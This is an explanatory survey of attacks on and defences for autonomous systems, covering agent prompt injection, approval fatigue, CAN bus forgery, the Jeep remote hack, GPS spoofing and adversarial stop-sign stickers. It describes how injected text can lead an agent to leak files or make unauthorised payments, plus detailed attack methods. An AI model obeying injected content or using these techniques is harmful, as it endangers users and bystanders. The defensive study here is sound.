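# Defending autonomous systems, their users and their environment against adversarial attacks

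## What autonomous systems are and where they can be attacked

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses or reads its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots are physical systems, which can collide with people or objects. Software agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. They often hold passwords and private files and can make payments. Because nobody checks each step, a person who can deceive either kind of system can often direct what it does.

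### From sensing to acting

When a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the road. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, record the car's own movement. Localisation software uses these readings, usually with a detailed map, to calculate the car's position precisely enough to identify its lane. Perception software finds the objects nearby and labels one of them a cyclist. Tracking follows her from one camera frame to the next, prediction estimates where she will be in a few seconds, and planning picks a path and a speed that leave her room. Control turns the plan into steering and braking, and the process repeats with new sensor readings as the car moves.

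*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and describes much the same chain in drones and ground robots. A drone relies on its inertial unit because it must correct its balance hundreds of times a second, while a car needs lane-level precision and so relies more on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate.

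Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) point out in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that perception results pass into planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a perception error can grow as it moves through the later stages. It can also disappear along the way, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a false reading matters only if it persists through fusion and the later stages. Some newer designs replace the chain with a single network that maps camera images directly to driving actions, which leaves engineers fewer places to catch an error.

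A software agent runs a similar loop on text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it. The scaffolding puts the request in the model's input, along with a description of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a short structured instruction, in this case to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the model's input. The model then produces another call, perhaps to open an attachment, and after that one to make the payment.

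The user's request and the plumber's email both reach the model as text. The model should follow the request and treat the email only as data, but nothing guarantees that it will. Prompt injection exploits this with text or images that the model receives as data but follows as instructions. It is indirect when it arrives through content the user did not write. SQL injection is an older, similar attack in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the defences against SQL injection as mature and lists prompt injection as an open problem.

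### The attack surface

The attack surface is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence a system, its users or its environment.

The system itself consists of sensors, networks, software and the learned model. An attacker can feed a sensor a counterfeit signal (spoofing), send false commands over a network, exploit a bug, or tamper with the data on which developers train the model. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examined ten published attacks on car components and found that seven went through a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while four attacked a cryptographic computation. Ten research papers are not a sample of real crime, but they suggest checking those mechanisms before the cryptography.

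Each tool added to a software agent enlarges its attack surface, and tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an agent with a file reader and an email sender can send private files out of an organisation. A security review that examines tools one at a time will miss this risk. Agents also often hold access tokens for mail, payment and cloud services, according to *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), so anyone who steers the agent can use the access those tokens grant.

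Users are the riders in a car, the operators who watch over a fleet, the people who approve an agent's actions and the people who rely on its results. An attacker can deceive them directly or take advantage of their inattention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" without paying close attention because a programming agent asks permission too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify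 replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real programmers because they were not working on their own code. Still, real programmers would have to be far more careful than these testers for their approval to be a strong barrier.

The environment is everything a system senses, reads and acts on, including roads, signs, radio signals, web pages, tools, other machines and bystanders. It has two roles that are easy to confuse.

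In one role, the environment is a channel through which an attacker deceives the system. Without breaking into the system's software, the attacker can alter a road sign, broadcast a false satellite signal, build a web page as a trap for agents or set a traffic cone on a robotaxi. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, separates interference with raw sensor data from changes to real things that the robot perceives correctly, such as a label or a display. A better camera helps against sensor interference but not against a printed sign that carries a hostile instruction, because the robot already reads the sign correctly.

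The environment can also be a victim when someone hijacks a system, which may then harm a pedestrian, a company's database or another agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), which studies a framework for personal agents on users' own computers, describes how a compromised agent could spread an attack across a network by passing hostile content to other agents. NIST asks about a similar range of counterparties: people who are not using the agent themselves, web services, machinery and other agents. Many of the people affected never agreed to the risk. Sometimes the user is the attacker. Breier and Hou give the example of an owner who bypasses the speed limiter on their own car, endangering everyone else on the road.

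The environment can be both the channel and the victim of a single attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a malicious document that enters from the environment, corrupts the agent's reasoning through indirect prompt injection, persists in its memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. Input checks protect the channel, but if they fail, restrictions on the agent's outputs can still protect the victim.

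### Threat models

No defence works against every attacker, so a claim of security needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes three attacker goals: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information from it. For a robotaxi, these would mean stranding it, steering it wrongly, or learning about its passengers. A defence against one kind of attack may not help against another, and may even make it easier. For example, a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree is harder to steer into an obstacle but easier to strand.

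Attackers differ in how much they know about the learned system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they test a system against its worst case.

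An attacker's access matters as much as their knowledge. Breier and Hou describe five kinds of attacker who might target a car's electronics: the owner, who has unlimited time; a workshop, which has hours or days; a stranger, who has minutes or hours; an analyst, who buys a spare part of the same type and takes it to a laboratory; and a remote attacker, who already runs code on the car but cannot touch it.

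Budget covers time, skill and tools. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, offers a way to add all of this up. Assessors score five factors, and a lower total means an easier attack. These are the standard's example values, as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
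| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |
| Feasibility by total | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low |

An attack that takes a proficient person a week, with specialised tools and public information, scores 8 points if the attacker owns the car, so its feasibility is rated high. A stranger attacking the same car, who would have to remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed, has a difficult window of opportunity, which adds 10 points and lowers the feasibility rating to medium.

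Publishing an attack also changes its score. The first person to attack a component may need months of experiment, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. Breier and Hou gave one technique, disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses, all four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. Inside knowledge affects the score as well. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) shows that the total is 13 points lower, and feasibility two bands higher, when an attacker doesn't need confidential design data about the vehicle. A new paper can therefore make both these ratings and any defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance out of date.

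### Faults and attacks

Tools built to protect machines against accidents can fail against an opponent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a checksum, a number computed from a message. The sender attaches it, and the receiver recomputes it to check whether noise has corrupted the message. An opponent who rewrites the message can recompute the checksum too, so the receiver won't detect the change. Stopping the opponent requires a message authentication code, which can only be computed with a secret key.

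An attack on a car can look the same from the outside as a chance failure. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure of perception. The attacker, however, chooses when and where it happens.

Suppose a car's software fails in one scene in 100,000, when low sun, a wet road and a parked lorry line up in a particular way. A car that met a thousand scenes a week would encounter this one about once in two years. An attacker who can recreate the scene at a junction can cause the failure in every passing car that runs the software. Let P(x) be how often scene x comes up and f(x) the probability that the car fails in it. Ordinary road testing estimates the average failure rate, which is the sum of P(x)·f(x) over all scenes. The attacker chooses x, and so can get the largest value of f(x).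 If the car always fails in the bad scene and never elsewhere, the average is 0.00001 and the maximum is 1. More random driving would make the estimate of the average more precise but provide almost no information about the maximum.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this gap in simulation at DeepMind. They trained software to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. Under random testing, the typical trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 300,000 random tests, roughly as many episodes as the training took, would have about a one in fifteen chance of finding no falls. They then used a second program to choose the starting positions, guided by the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. It found a fall after about 33 episodes. In a simulated driving task, this method cut the number of episodes needed to find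 a failure from about 1,000 to five.

The guided search picked only from starting positions that random testing could also have drawn. The experiment therefore understates the problem, because an attacker with a sticker or a laser can create conditions that no ordinary test contains. But the search also had advantages over a real attacker, who rarely has the target's training records and cannot repeatedly crash a real car unnoticed.

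Reducing ordinary errors still gives some protection against an attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the errors image classifiers make under random noise with the nearest error a deliberate search can find. In one comparison, an ordinary error and a deliberately constructed one, both labelled "elephant", lay in the same connected region of possible images. The attacker seems to be finding existing errors. Removing most of them makes the search longer, but an attacker can still succeed by finding one that remains.

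*Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, explains that attackers choose the path of least effort. Assessors in the car industry therefore rate how much effort an attack takes and leave out its probability of occurrence.

### Four things a defence can do

A defender can make a component harder to deceive, cross-check it, limit what it may do, or recover after it has failed. Banks protect cards in all four ways. The chip is harder to counterfeit than the old magnetic stripe. When a payment looks odd, the bank messages the owner to check. A daily limit caps what a thief can withdraw, and if a thief does take money, the bank blocks the card and refunds the owner.

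Developers often make a component of an autonomous system harder to deceive by training it on attacks. They search for inputs that cause failures and include them in training, a use that Uesato and colleagues propose for their own search method. It is always uncertain how far the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training.

Cross-checking might mean comparing camera and lidar readings, or having a separate program review an agent's proposed action. Anthropic reports that in its experiment, an automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of the human testers had approved. The test used planted commands, however, and an attacker who studies the checker can look for commands it misses.

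Limiting what a system can do helps even if nobody spots the deception. The main rule is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task needs. An agent that can read invoices but cannot pay them will not pay a false one, however persuasive the email. Limits also make systems less convenient. Anthropic describes the sandbox, a sealed-off space in which an agent's tools run, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

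Recovery is the least developed for agents. In January 2026, NIST was still asking developers how far undo functions and rollbacks had been put into practice. An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely usually falls back to a safe stop, which usually means standing still. Feng and colleagues treat recoverability as a property separate from robustness because physical actions are typically irreversible. A robot that has dropped a load on someone's foot can call for help, but it cannot undo the injury. Some software actions are irreversible too. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot undo the leak of a document that someone has already read.

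## From 2010: vehicles taken over through their networks and navigation signals

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run the engine, brakes, steering, locks and radio. They exchange readings and commands over shared wires, and for decades a unit could not check who had sent a message. Civilian satellite positioning has had the same weakness. Researchers began to exploit it in both systems around 2010, and engineers are still adding the missing checks.

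### A network that does not identify the sender

The Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, is the most common of these shared networks. Bosch released it in 1986 to replace bundles of separate cables. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the bus works and reviews 150 papers on its security.

Two wires connect all the units, and the voltage between them represents a 0 or a 1. Any unit may transmit when the bus is idle, and all the others receive what it sends. A classic message, or frame, carries at most eight bytes of data and usually an 11-bit identifier, which gives the type of message (wheel speed, for instance), not the sender. If two units start at the same moment, each compares the bits it sends with those on the bus. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and waits. The message with the lower identifier gets through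 undamaged, so engineers give urgent messages low identifiers.

Normally only one unit sends each identifier, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. Each frame includes a checksum, which detects errors caused by noise but not forgery. The brakes therefore cannot distinguish a genuine speed reading from a forged one sent by the radio.

An attacker can also exploit CAN's fault handling. Every unit counts its own errors, adding 8 for each failed transmission. Once the count passes 255, as it does after 32 failures in a row, the unit disconnects itself so that one broken part cannot block the rest. An attacker who repeatedly causes collisions with a healthy unit's messages can force it off the bus and then send false messages in its place, with its usual identifier and at its usual rate. Researchers call this a masquerade attack.

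### From the radio to the brakes

In 2010, teams at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego attached their own equipment to the internal network of a production car. They sent messages over this network that changed the speedometer reading, stopped the engine, and applied or released individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to a car could cut the brake lines.

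The same groups answered in 2011 with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, in which Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took control of a car without touching it. They got in through a diagnostic device that mechanics plug into cars, a doctored song file, the hands-free Bluetooth system, and a phone call to the car's cellular modem. The music player offered a route to the brakes because carmakers had connected media systems to the CAN bus, so that these systems could sound warning chimes or receive software updates the same way as other units. The groups also tracked the car's location and listened to conversations in the cabin.

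Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, named the cars they studied and documented their attacks in detail, which neither earlier paper had done. Working from inside a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, they found that they could also steer the cars, because the steering unit accepted commands from the bus for automatic parking. Toyota responded that it was concerned with remote attacks and believed its systems were secure. The pair then compared the network layouts of many models to find a good target for a remote attack, and bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

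In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they attacked a Jeep through its entertainment unit, which had a cellular connection and links to both of the car's CAN buses. One of these buses served the brakes, steering and engine. They reached an internal service on the unit over the cellular network and used it to run their own code on the unit's main chip. That chip could not send CAN messages, so they used it to replace the software on a second chip, which handled the buses. In *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023) say this was possible because the car lacked code signing, so it did not check whether new software came from the manufacturer. The replacement software let Valasek and Miller send CAN messages to a vulnerable Jeep anywhere in the United States.

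Valasek and Miller had limited physical control of the Jeep. To disable the brakes, they used a diagnostic command meant for mechanics, which most units ignore above 5 to 10 miles per hour. To steer, they first had to silence the real parking unit, because the parking system shut down when their false commands conflicted with genuine ones. This also required a diagnostic command, so it too worked only at low speed. The Prius had been easier to manipulate because, when it received contradictory braking messages, it acted on whichever came more often. The Jeep instead switched off its collision prevention, which is safer but gives an attacker an easy way to disable a safety feature. Valasek and Miller put little effort into getting around these limits, and noted that an attacker who could forge the speed reading might do so.

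They had told Fiat Chrysler about the first flaw in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, and the magazine *Wired* published an account of the hack five days later. By 24 July the mobile operator Sprint had blocked the route across its network and Fiat Chrysler had recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company recalled another 7,810 in September (Fortune, 2015).

The American road safety regulator then looked for real victims by reviewing 30 reports in which owners suspected hacking or might have had reason to. It confirmed no hacking in any of them, according to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. Twenty-six of the reports came after the *Wired* article. The Jeep attack showed that strangers could reach a car's controls from across the country, but there is no evidence that criminals ever used this flaw to do so.

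### What each defence stops

An obvious remedy for the Jeep's layout was a gateway between its networks, a unit that connects two buses and passes on only the messages its rules allow. The radio might receive the car's speed, for example, but not be able to send brake commands. This stops an attacker who has taken over only the radio. But a gateway can't block messages that the car needs, and an attacker who rewrites its software can change its rules. The Jeep's second chip had been a barrier of this kind until Valasek and Miller reprogrammed it. A gateway also doesn't stop someone who attaches a device directly to the critical bus. Serag and colleagues mention that thieves reach this bus by breaking in behind a bumper or headlight.

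Signed firmware protects the gateway. The manufacturer signs each software release with a secret key, and the unit refuses any release whose signature fails. If the Jeep's second chip had done this, the attack would have needed another flaw at that stage. But a signature proves only who issued the software, which can still contain bugs. An attacker who exploits one while the unit is running doesn't need to install anything.

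Message authentication adds the missing sender check. The sending unit uses a secret key to compute a message authentication code, or tag, from the message and a counter, and attaches the tag to the message. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded message. A standard tag is 128 bits long, but a classic CAN frame holds only 64 bits of data. SecOC, the scheme in the industry's common AUTOSAR software standard, therefore shortens the tag. One of its profiles uses 24 bits for the tag and 8 for the counter, which together take up half of the frame's data space. A blind guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries, which is acceptable if the receiver detects repeated failures.

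Sharing keys is a bigger problem than finding space for tags in each message. Many units need to read the same message, so they often share one key, and any unit that can use it to check a tag can also create one. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) describes the same problem in two newer security schemes, where a compromised member of the group can pose as the sender. One solution is a central monitor that shares a different key with each unit and destroys forged frames during transmission. In another, called TESLA, the sender reveals the key only after sending the message. Receivers store the message and check it when the key arrives. By then a forger can no longer use the key, but the delay makes TESLA poorly suited to brake commands.

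Even where carmakers use SecOC, it doesn't cover everything on the bus. Diagnostic data and new firmware are often too long for one frame, so units split them and add control fields with the total length and the order of the pieces. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) presents eight new attacks on this splitting process. Three still work on vehicles with SecOC, because the tag protects the reassembled message and not the control fields. The attacks can interrupt diagnosis and firmware updates.

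Authentication also cannot stop a hostile unit from flooding the bus with top-priority messages, which prevents the other units from transmitting even if every receiver rejects the messages as forgeries. Researchers have paid this problem little attention. Serag and colleagues classified 107 papers proposing defences. In 88 of them the defence mainly protects the integrity of messages, and in only five it mainly protects availability.

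Intrusion detection is easier to add to an existing car, since a single monitoring unit can listen to the whole bus. It learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five published detectors on seven public datasets, training them only on attack-free traffic. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P) with the share of attacks found (recall, R) as 2PR/(P + R). For three of the detectors they broke the results down by type of attack:

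| Attack | Rules linking vehicle states | Order of identifiers | Message statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the bus | 86.1% | 40.7% | 94.2% |
| Injecting a chosen identifier | 65.2% | 29.0% | 90.4% |
| Altering a chosen signal | 69.7% | 36.5% | 33.8% |
| Replaying old messages | 50.7% | 26.3% | 2.7% |
| Silencing a unit | 13.5% | 3.9% | 6.2% |

The detectors do best against the noisiest attacks, and their results vary greatly between cars. The detector based on vehicle states scored 30% on an Opel Astra and 89% on a Renault Clio, although the attacks were identical. Each of the five detectors did well on the data its inventors had used, so a high score in a single paper is weak evidence about any other model of car. Even these figures are generous, because for detectors that output a score, Koltai and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, which a carmaker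 can't do without knowing the attacks in advance.

A masquerade attack defeats detectors that rely on timing, because the forged messages keep the timing of the originals. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) therefore uses the decoded contents of messages. Other detectors try to identify each unit by small peculiarities in its voltage. Koltai and colleagues point out that almost nobody has tested detectors against an attacker who knows how they work and adapts to them.

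False alarms limit what a car can do with a warning. If the car's data bus carries 2,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, the driver would get a false alarm roughly every eight minutes. Braking at each one would be more dangerous than the attack, so such a detector is better suited to sending logs to the manufacturer than to intervening on the road.

Remote updates shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. In 2015 Jeep owners had to install the patch from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Sprint's block protected cars without the owners doing anything, but Valasek and Miller noted that an attacker could still reach an unpatched car from close by, over Wi-Fi or through a small private cell station. But remote updates also create a fleet-wide risk. An attacker who obtains the manufacturer's signing key and access to its update server could reach every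 car, so the keys need stronger protection than any single car.

Replacing CAN would not remove most of these problems. Serag and colleagues examined three newer networks and found that they share most of the root causes of CAN's weaknesses, since any network in which many units use one channel is open to flooding and impersonation. They also conclude that CAN is easier to secure than is commonly thought.

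### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 has made some of this work a condition of selling vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it. In the EU it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which covers a vehicle from development until after production ends. For each vehicle type it must then assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test them. It must also monitor for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authorities at least once a year. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The United States has adopted neither regulation and relies on voluntary guidance and its power to order recalls.

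ISO/SAE 21434, whose attack ratings the previous section explained, describes how to analyse threats, derive security goals, verify that the design meets them, and handle vulnerabilities until the vehicle is retired. It is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so two compliant cars may differ greatly in how they protect their buses. This lets the rules keep up with new attacks, but a buyer can learn little from a certificate about how hard the car is to break into.

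Older cars stay on the road for many years. In April 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive demonstrated an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf, using a route that closely resembles the one from 2011. The team got in through Bluetooth in the entertainment unit, moved on to the internal network and could then turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

Some of the same mistakes have appeared in robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared one built-in encryption key, an even weaker design than sharing a key among the units of a single car. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could take full control of others within radio range, and a compromised robot could then attack the next one without human help.

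### Finding a position from signal delays

Checkoway and colleagues dismissed satellite positioning as a way to break into a car's software, because receivers processed the signals mostly in dedicated hardware. But an attacker can use false positioning signals to send a vehicle to the wrong place without breaking into its software.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the calculated distance by about 30 metres. The receiver's own clock is far too poor for this, so its error becomes another unknown to solve for. For each satellite *i*,

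measured distance *i* = |**x** − **s***i*| + *c*·*b*

where **x** is the receiver's position, **s***i* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. Position has three coordinates and the clock adds a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Jamming and spoofing exploit the faintness of satellite navigation signals, which come from about 20,000 kilometres away. A jammer drowns out the signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and usually reports the loss. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the position is wrong. A vehicle can respond to jamming by slowing down or switching to other sensors, but it will not respond to spoofing that goes undetected.

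The format of the civilian GPS signal is public, so a spoofer can imitate it. To capture a receiver without interrupting it, the spoofer first matches the genuine signals as they arrive at the victim's antenna, then transmits slightly more strongly until the receiver follows the counterfeit. The spoofer can then change the delays gradually. If every delay grows by the same amount, only the clock error *b* changes. To move the calculated position, the spoofer must change the delays by different amounts, chosen so that the delays still correspond to a single point.

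Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the navigation signals of a small helicopter drone in June 2012, at the White Sands test range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering when the false signals made it appear to be rising. Its autopilot compensated by descending, though the spoofer had sent it no command, and a safety pilot had to take over before the drone hit the ground.

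A year later the group used the same approach on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent and the spoofer on board. Their signals made the yacht appear to drift slightly off course. When the crew corrected the apparent drift, they steered the yacht off its true course, while the electronic chart showed it back on course and no alarm sounded. The attack worked because the officers responded as good seamanship required to the false position. Both tests took place under favourable conditions, and capturing a distant, fast-moving target is harder.

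### Checking the signal

OSNMA, a service for authenticating messages from the European satellite system Galileo, became operational in July 2025. It uses the TESLA method described above for cars. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a tag and reveals the key some seconds later. The receiver then checks the tag and verifies that the key belongs to a chain with a trusted origin. This prevents a spoofer from inventing satellite orbits or clock data. The delay that makes TESLA awkward for brakes is tolerable here because this data changes slowly.

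OSNMA protects the navigation data but not the signal's travel time. An attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals with a small delay, which changes the measured distances but leaves the authentication tags intact. OSNMA does not protect against jamming, and it covers only Galileo, so a receiver that also accepts unauthenticated GPS signals needs a rule for handling conflicts between the two.

A receiver with several antenna elements can detect spoofing without relying on the content of the signal. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all arrive from one direction. The receiver can detect that common direction by comparing tiny differences in arrival between the elements, then reduce its sensitivity there, which also works against jammers. The number of elements limits how many directions it can suppress, so several transmitters in different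 places can overwhelm it. The extra size, weight and cost are also hard to accommodate on a small drone.

No radio signal can alter what a vehicle's inertial sensors measure. If the satellite position jumps 200 metres while these sensors show steady motion, the jump is false. But inertial navigation calculates position by adding up small measurements, so its errors grow. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. A plausible error for an inexpensive sensor, 0.01 metres per second squared, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. Inertial sensors can reveal a sudden jump and keep track of position during a short loss of signal, but they cannot replace satellites on a long journey. They can also miss a false position that drifts slowly enough to stay within the error the system is designed to tolerate.

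Interference has become routine near conflict zones. The airline association IATA and the European aviation regulator EASA reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing their GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. These counts mix deliberate attacks on aircraft with the side effects of military jamming aimed at drones, and more diligent reporting may account for part of the rise. At sea, the ship-tracking company Windward counted nearly a thousand affected vessels a day around the Persian Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Most pilots and ships' officers can fall back on radio beacons, radar or sight, but a small drone that navigates by satellite alone may have to land wherever it is.

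## From 2013: altered signs, false laser echoes and the first attempts at robust perception

A self-driving car can go wrong even when no one has tampered with its software or the messages on its networks. It recognises objects with a learned model, which makes mistakes that an attacker can look for. In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, published methods for finding such mistakes. Other researchers attacked the sensors instead, using light, radio waves or sound to produce false data that even a perfect model would receive.

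### Searching for a mistake

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a learned model misreads it, often while people notice little or nothing wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let *f* be an image classifier with parameters θ, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. A loss function *J* gives a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image by a small amount δ to raise it:

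maximise over δ: *J*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change δ small. Researchers usually measure the size of δ either by the largest change to any one colour value (the L∞ norm) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer *y*\* instead minimises *J*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*\*). An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each colour value, then take a small step in the most damaging direction and repeat.

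Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2014 why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. A simple model might multiply each colour value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Changing each one by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to see. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.12. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every change pushes the total the same way, and it moves by about 45. Real networks are more complicated, but near any one image they often behave enough like this for the attack to work.

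### From an image file to a stop sign

An attacker on the street cannot edit the image inside a car's computer. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. But *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues soon questioned whether such attacks would still work under realistic changes of view. A car approaching a sign sees it from a different distance and angle in every frame.

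Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the changes of view in the search. Let *t* be a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or some camera noise, drawn at random from a chosen set *T*. The attacker looks for an altered image *x*′ that works on average across the set:

maximise over *x*′: average over *t* of [ log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ·*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

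The first term is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label. The second term penalises visible differences *d*, with weight λ. At each step the program samples new transformations and follows the average gradient. For a solid object, *t* includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint, so the search produces a surface pattern that works from many sides.

The group printed a plastic turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, a turtle in two and something else in 16. It also labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photos. An attacker who wants to cover a wider range of views generally has to make the pattern more visible.

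Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs. They averaged over photographs of real signs as well as synthetic changes, since a simulation can miss physical effects. They also added a mask *M*, which confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and a penalty *NPS* for colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

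minimise over δ: λ‖*M*·δ‖ + *NPS* + average over *i* of *J*(*f*θ(*xi* + *Ti*(*M*·δ)), *y*\*)

Here *xi* is one photograph of the sign, and *Ti* turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in that photograph. The mask let the group shape the stickers like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing and tend to ignore.

They built two classifiers, one trained on 17 types of American sign (91% accurate on test images) and one trained on German signs but with American stop signs (95.7%). In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the road test, they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier output the attacker's chosen speed limit and had correctly classified an unaltered sign under matching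 conditions.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from 15 positions | Success in frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American | 67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti lettering failed from five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, where a moving car would already have had to brake. A majority vote over the frames would not have helped against the black and white stickers either. But some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the American classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31, so a car that ignored uncertain readings might have discarded that result.

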